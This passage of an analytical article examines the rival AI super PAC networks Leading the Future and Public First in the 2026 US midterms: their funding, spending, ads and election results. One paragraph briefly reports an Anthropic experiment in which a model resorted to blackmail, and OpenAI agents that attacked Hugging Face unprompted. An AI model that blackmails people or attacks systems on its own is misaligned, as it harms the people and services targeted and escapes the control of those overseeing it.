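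The newsletter Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, a Washington policy strategist, who says congressional offices routinely attribute LTF's wishes to OpenAI. If he is right, OpenAI gets some of the influence and some of the blame whether or not it directs LTF. Obsolete also quotes the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer, who points out that a company can either disown its executives' personal donations or take credit for them. The same is true of Dario Amodei's personal gift to the Public First super PAC.

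Anthropic's link to Public First is better documented, because the company itself gave about 40% of the money that Public First Action has announced. The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections only partly answers the charge that Public First serves the company, since lobbying and public education can also shape laws.

Huxiu bases the commercial argument on Project Glasswing. In that project, Anthropic warned that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and offered twelve organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, access to such a model. The price was $125 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output. A company that profits from a danger has a reason to talk about it, but Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the project is weak evidence that it was warning people in order to make money.

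The groups' demands are a better test of whether they serve Anthropic. ARI wants binding standards and mandatory audits, which would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, and the bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than that. Public First's independence is harder to judge because its demands are vaguer and it relies on Anthropic for so much of its funding. The charge that it serves Anthropic is plausible but unproved.

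### The "doomers" and their donors

In November 2025, shortly before Public First launched, Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reported that his evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. It also quoted a reply that AI has "huge potential upsides" and some unprecedented risks, and that the work to manage those risks is nonpartisan.

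Sacks was right that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funds groups like ARI. But the poll is not evidence that this money changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in too many other ways. Much of the American hostility to AI is also about jobs and data centres. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centres in their city, and a donor-funded campaign about superintelligent AI seems unlikely to be the reason.

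The charge of exaggeration has some support. In one Anthropic experiment, a model used blackmail 96% of the time, but only after researchers had closed off every legitimate alternative. Anthropic's report made this clear, as Huxiu notes, but headlines and short videos often left it out. Even so, AI's critics have stronger evidence than they had when Sacks made the charge. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own, without anyone inventing a scenario.

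The people issuing the warnings also seem to believe them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Sincerity counts against the idea that the fear is only a sales pitch, though they could still be wrong.

### Donors, payments and advertisements compared

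| Question | LTF | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Are the donors named? | Yes for the main super PAC; Build American AI need not name its donors | Partly; the super PACs name Public First Action, which need not name its donors |
| Can the payments be traced? | Often only to Summit Ridge or Lantern, according to the complaint | The complaint does not concern its super PACs |
| Do the advertisements mention AI? | Some do; others concern immigration enforcement | Not always; one praised a senator's work on child safety online |

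LTF's main super PAC is more open about its donors than the rival network, because much of that network's election money comes through Public First Action, a nonprofit. This is legal but awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent. LTF, however, has more to explain about payments. Money that either nonprofit spends on general issue advertising mostly doesn't appear in FEC filings.

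The Washington Post reported in May 2026 that a tech industry super PAC was running ads about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, under a headline that quoted the explanation "It's called winning." According to Obsolete, the crypto industry's super PAC, on which LTF modelled itself, also used whatever attack worked best and left crypto out of its ads. This is common in American politics, but a voter who sees such an ad cannot learn from it what the sponsor wants from Congress.

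Public First did something similar in February, when one of its ads praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, for her work on protecting children online. But child safety is one of the reasons Public First gives for regulating AI, whereas immigration enforcement is unrelated to LTF's case for a single national AI law.

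## Where did the money go in 2026, and which side won?

The most expensive fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York City, which Public First lost. In November, Public First's candidates did better than Leading the Future's in the close races, but party affiliation seems to explain most of those results.

### The race for New York's 12th District

LTF's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running to replace Representative Jerry Nadler. LTF chose him because he had co-written the RAISE Act. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs were mostly "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on regulation.

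The message was expensive for both sides. Sledge counted what each network spent in the primaries:

| Network | All primaries | On Bores | Share on Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | $27.38 million | $8.16 million, against him | 30% |
| Public First | $23.33 million | $13.16 million, for him | 56% |
| Both | $50.7 million | $21.3 million | 42% |

Public First outspent LTF in New York's 12th District but had much less left for other races. In the other primaries, LTF spent about $19 million and Public First about $10 million.

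LTF helped to defeat Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher in the congressional primary on 23 June. But Lasher, like Bores, had supported the RAISE Act. He co-sponsored it and also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

State legislators could read the result as a warning that writing an AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising if they later run for Congress. Bores's allies think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI policy group, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores himself said in The Intercept that LTF's money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

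Calvin's account leaves out Public First's $13 million, which presumably also helped Bores climb. The result doesn't show how much of his rise came from backlash and how much from advertising in his favour. But the claim about publicity is plausible, since the race became the best-known AI fight in the country. LTF's warning to legislators is also weaker than it would have wanted, because they could notice that writing an AI law attracted more money in support than in opposition.

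When Axios asked about the loss, LTF's Josh Vlasto did not celebrate it and said only that the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had opposed preemption, won his race for the state Senate after openly attacking AI super PAC money. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

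### The other primaries

Most of the other candidates the networks backed won their primaries. By July, 25 of LTF's 28 candidates had won, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost, according to the article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

These primaries were much cheaper. In Texas, LTF's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 to air an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", and he won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that LTF also spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary in North Carolina's 1st District, and that Public First spent $960,000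 on Rhett Marques's in Alabama's 2nd. Both candidates won their nominations and then lost in November.

A few hundred thousand dollars can matter more in a primary than in a general election, because fewer people vote and they can't choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one. The networks' money is therefore more likely to have affected primaries than general elections, but it is hard to say which primaries it affected.

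### The general election

LTF became much more cautious after the summer. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. LTF ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

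Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but LTF also had an ordinary reason to prefer safe seats. A candidate who is certain to win will be in Congress when it votes on AI, and modest support may earn some goodwill.

The big exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican trying to keep her late brother's Senate seat. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Other counts of the spending are lower. White gives nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff, and FEC records cited by Gage show $3.2 million. By any of these counts, LTF spent more on this race than on any other competitive race in November. LTF also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana's 1st District, who also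 lost.

Public First did better that night. It spent $3.5 million supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI transparency law, who won in California's 11th District. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) credits Rutinel with sponsoring the country's first comprehensive AI bill.

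The pattern is clearer when we sort the candidates Gage named by party. Some of them received support in a primary rather than in the general election.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Wiener (California), Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida), De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas) |

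All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, LTF supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported Scott Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won, so LTF, which lost most of its other close races, won this one by backing the Democrat.

Every candidate attacked by two smaller groups that favour regulation lost in the general election. Guardrails Alliance attacked five candidates and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked six, with Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, on both lists. All but one were Republicans, so a Democratic wave may explain their losses. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. His loss is better evidence that the group's attacks worked, but it is only one race.

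### How much did the networks spend?

Published totals range from $63 million to $250 million because they cover different kinds of spending. The best figure for money spent on candidates is $79 million, from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. It covers AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, including primaries. White's headline figure of $250 million also includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry.

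Transformer's tracker gives a slightly lower total, $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage. It seems to miss some of LTF's spending. It shows $27.9 million for LTF's side over the whole cycle, but Sledge's figure for LTF's primaries and Bot Mutiny's for its general election races already add up to almost $35 million by late October.

Public First says its network spent $63 million, which is more than the $44.4 million that Transformer's tracker shows for all the super PACs in favour of regulation. The difference probably went on activities other than supporting or opposing federal candidates, such as the nonprofit's issue advertising. Bloomberg's total of $110 million is probably also a broad count. Public First's $63 million and LTF's roughly $37 million on candidates would make up about $100 million of it.

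By any of these counts, Public First and its allies spent at least as much on the election as LTF did. LTF had more cash than Public First's super PACs in the summer but left much of it unspent.

### Why the win rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate cheaply by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. In a hypothetical example, a network spends $100,000 on each of 17 candidates in safe seats and $2 million on each of three candidates in competitive races. If the 17 win and the three lose, the network can announce that 85% of its candidates won, even though it lost every race in which its money might have mattered and spent 78% of its money on losing candidates.

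Competitive and safe seats therefore need to be considered separately. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if independent raters call it a toss-up or leaning towards one party, and groups races rated likely or solid separately. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto industry's super PACs used safe seats to improve their public record, and LTF's general election spending followed a similar pattern.

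LTF's record depends on which races are counted. Its candidates won 25 of the 26 primaries they had completed by July (96%). By Gage's count, it won none of the three competitive general election races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one such race, South Carolina. The counts may differ partly because of North Carolina, where the LTF money that White found went to Buckhout's primary rather than her general election campaign.

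Public First's win rate also fell. It had won 10 of 11 races by July, but Bloomberg reported after the election that 10 of its 17 candidates had won, or 59%. That figure is no better than 96% as a measure of influence, though it looks more credible, because a win rate gives a $263,000 contribution to an incumbent's primary the same weight as millions of dollars spent on a newcomer.

Counting dollars instead of candidates avoids that problem. White's list of 4 November covers twelve competitive races with a known winner, and nine involved AI money. In those nine, about $7.6 million of AI money was spent on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. Graham and Buckhout, LTF's candidates, account for about $4.6 million of the losing money. Another $2.1 million came from Alliance for a Better Future, a separate group that supports both AI and Republicans, and almost $1 million was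 Public First's support for Marques. All of the winning money came from Public First and other groups that want stronger rules.

So the money on Carson's side did better in competitive races. The sum excludes four races that were still too close to call that morning, and it includes some primary spending.

### What else decided the results?

A count of wins cannot show how the candidates would have done without the money. The largest complication is the national swing toward Democrats. By the morning after the election, the Associated Press had them taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Later counts put the House gains above 40. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and the South Carolina seat had been Republican since 1964 (vanden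 Heuvel, 2026, *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*).

In a year like that, $4.8 million could have won Graham many votes but not enough to win the election. It could also have had no effect, or lost her votes by tying her to an unpopular industry. Her defeat is consistent with all three possibilities. Similarly, the winning Democrats whom Public First backed may have won by more because of its help, or may not have needed it.

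Voters were also angry about data centres. They voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Semafor also cited an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

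This is strong evidence of what voters think about data centres, at least in the places that voted on them. Towns usually hold such votes because a project has already upset people, so the 41 are not a fair sample of the country. The measures also didn't cover audits, safety standards or preemption, the subjects ARI and LTF disagree on. Someone who votes against a data centre over electricity bills may have no opinion on whether Congress should override New York's AI law.

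Curi found that both networks largely avoided AI in their television and digital ads, so a win for either network's candidate does not show that voters agreed with that network about AI.

### Did voters care about AI?

Polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters, partly because they asked different questions. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear, even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which has a strong interest in AI looking decisive.

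Other polls rank AI much lower. A Pew survey before the election put it 11th among 16 issues, according to *美国中期选举* ("The US Midterm Elections"), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (黄, 2026). A poll after the vote by the Republican firm Cygnal ranked AI last among the things that drove people's choices, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

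The 56% and 1% figures are less contradictory than they look because they come from different kinds of question. A voter can call several issues major factors in the exit poll, but nearly everyone asked for the one that mattered most will choose an issue other than AI, such as prices. Cygnal's respondents did have views about AI, and put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

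AI therefore seems to have concerned many voters but decided the votes of very few. Hashim similarly judged that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

### After the vote

LTF finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, so it can still threaten a candidate in a primary. In a statement after the results, quoted by Gage, LTF promised "a multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 "will show who actually cares." It will probably need new money by then, and it can't count on Greg Brockman to provide it.

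The bigger problem for LTF is whether legislators still fear it. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that members of Congress would fear it less because it had lost in South Carolina while groups on the other side did well. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October, before the votes came in, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Carson was more pleased. "We showed our might," he said after the election. Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) cites a Politico report of 13 November that he was likely to run for president and that donor groups sharing his views were encouraging him. If he runs, he won't be allowed to coordinate with the super PACs he helped to create.
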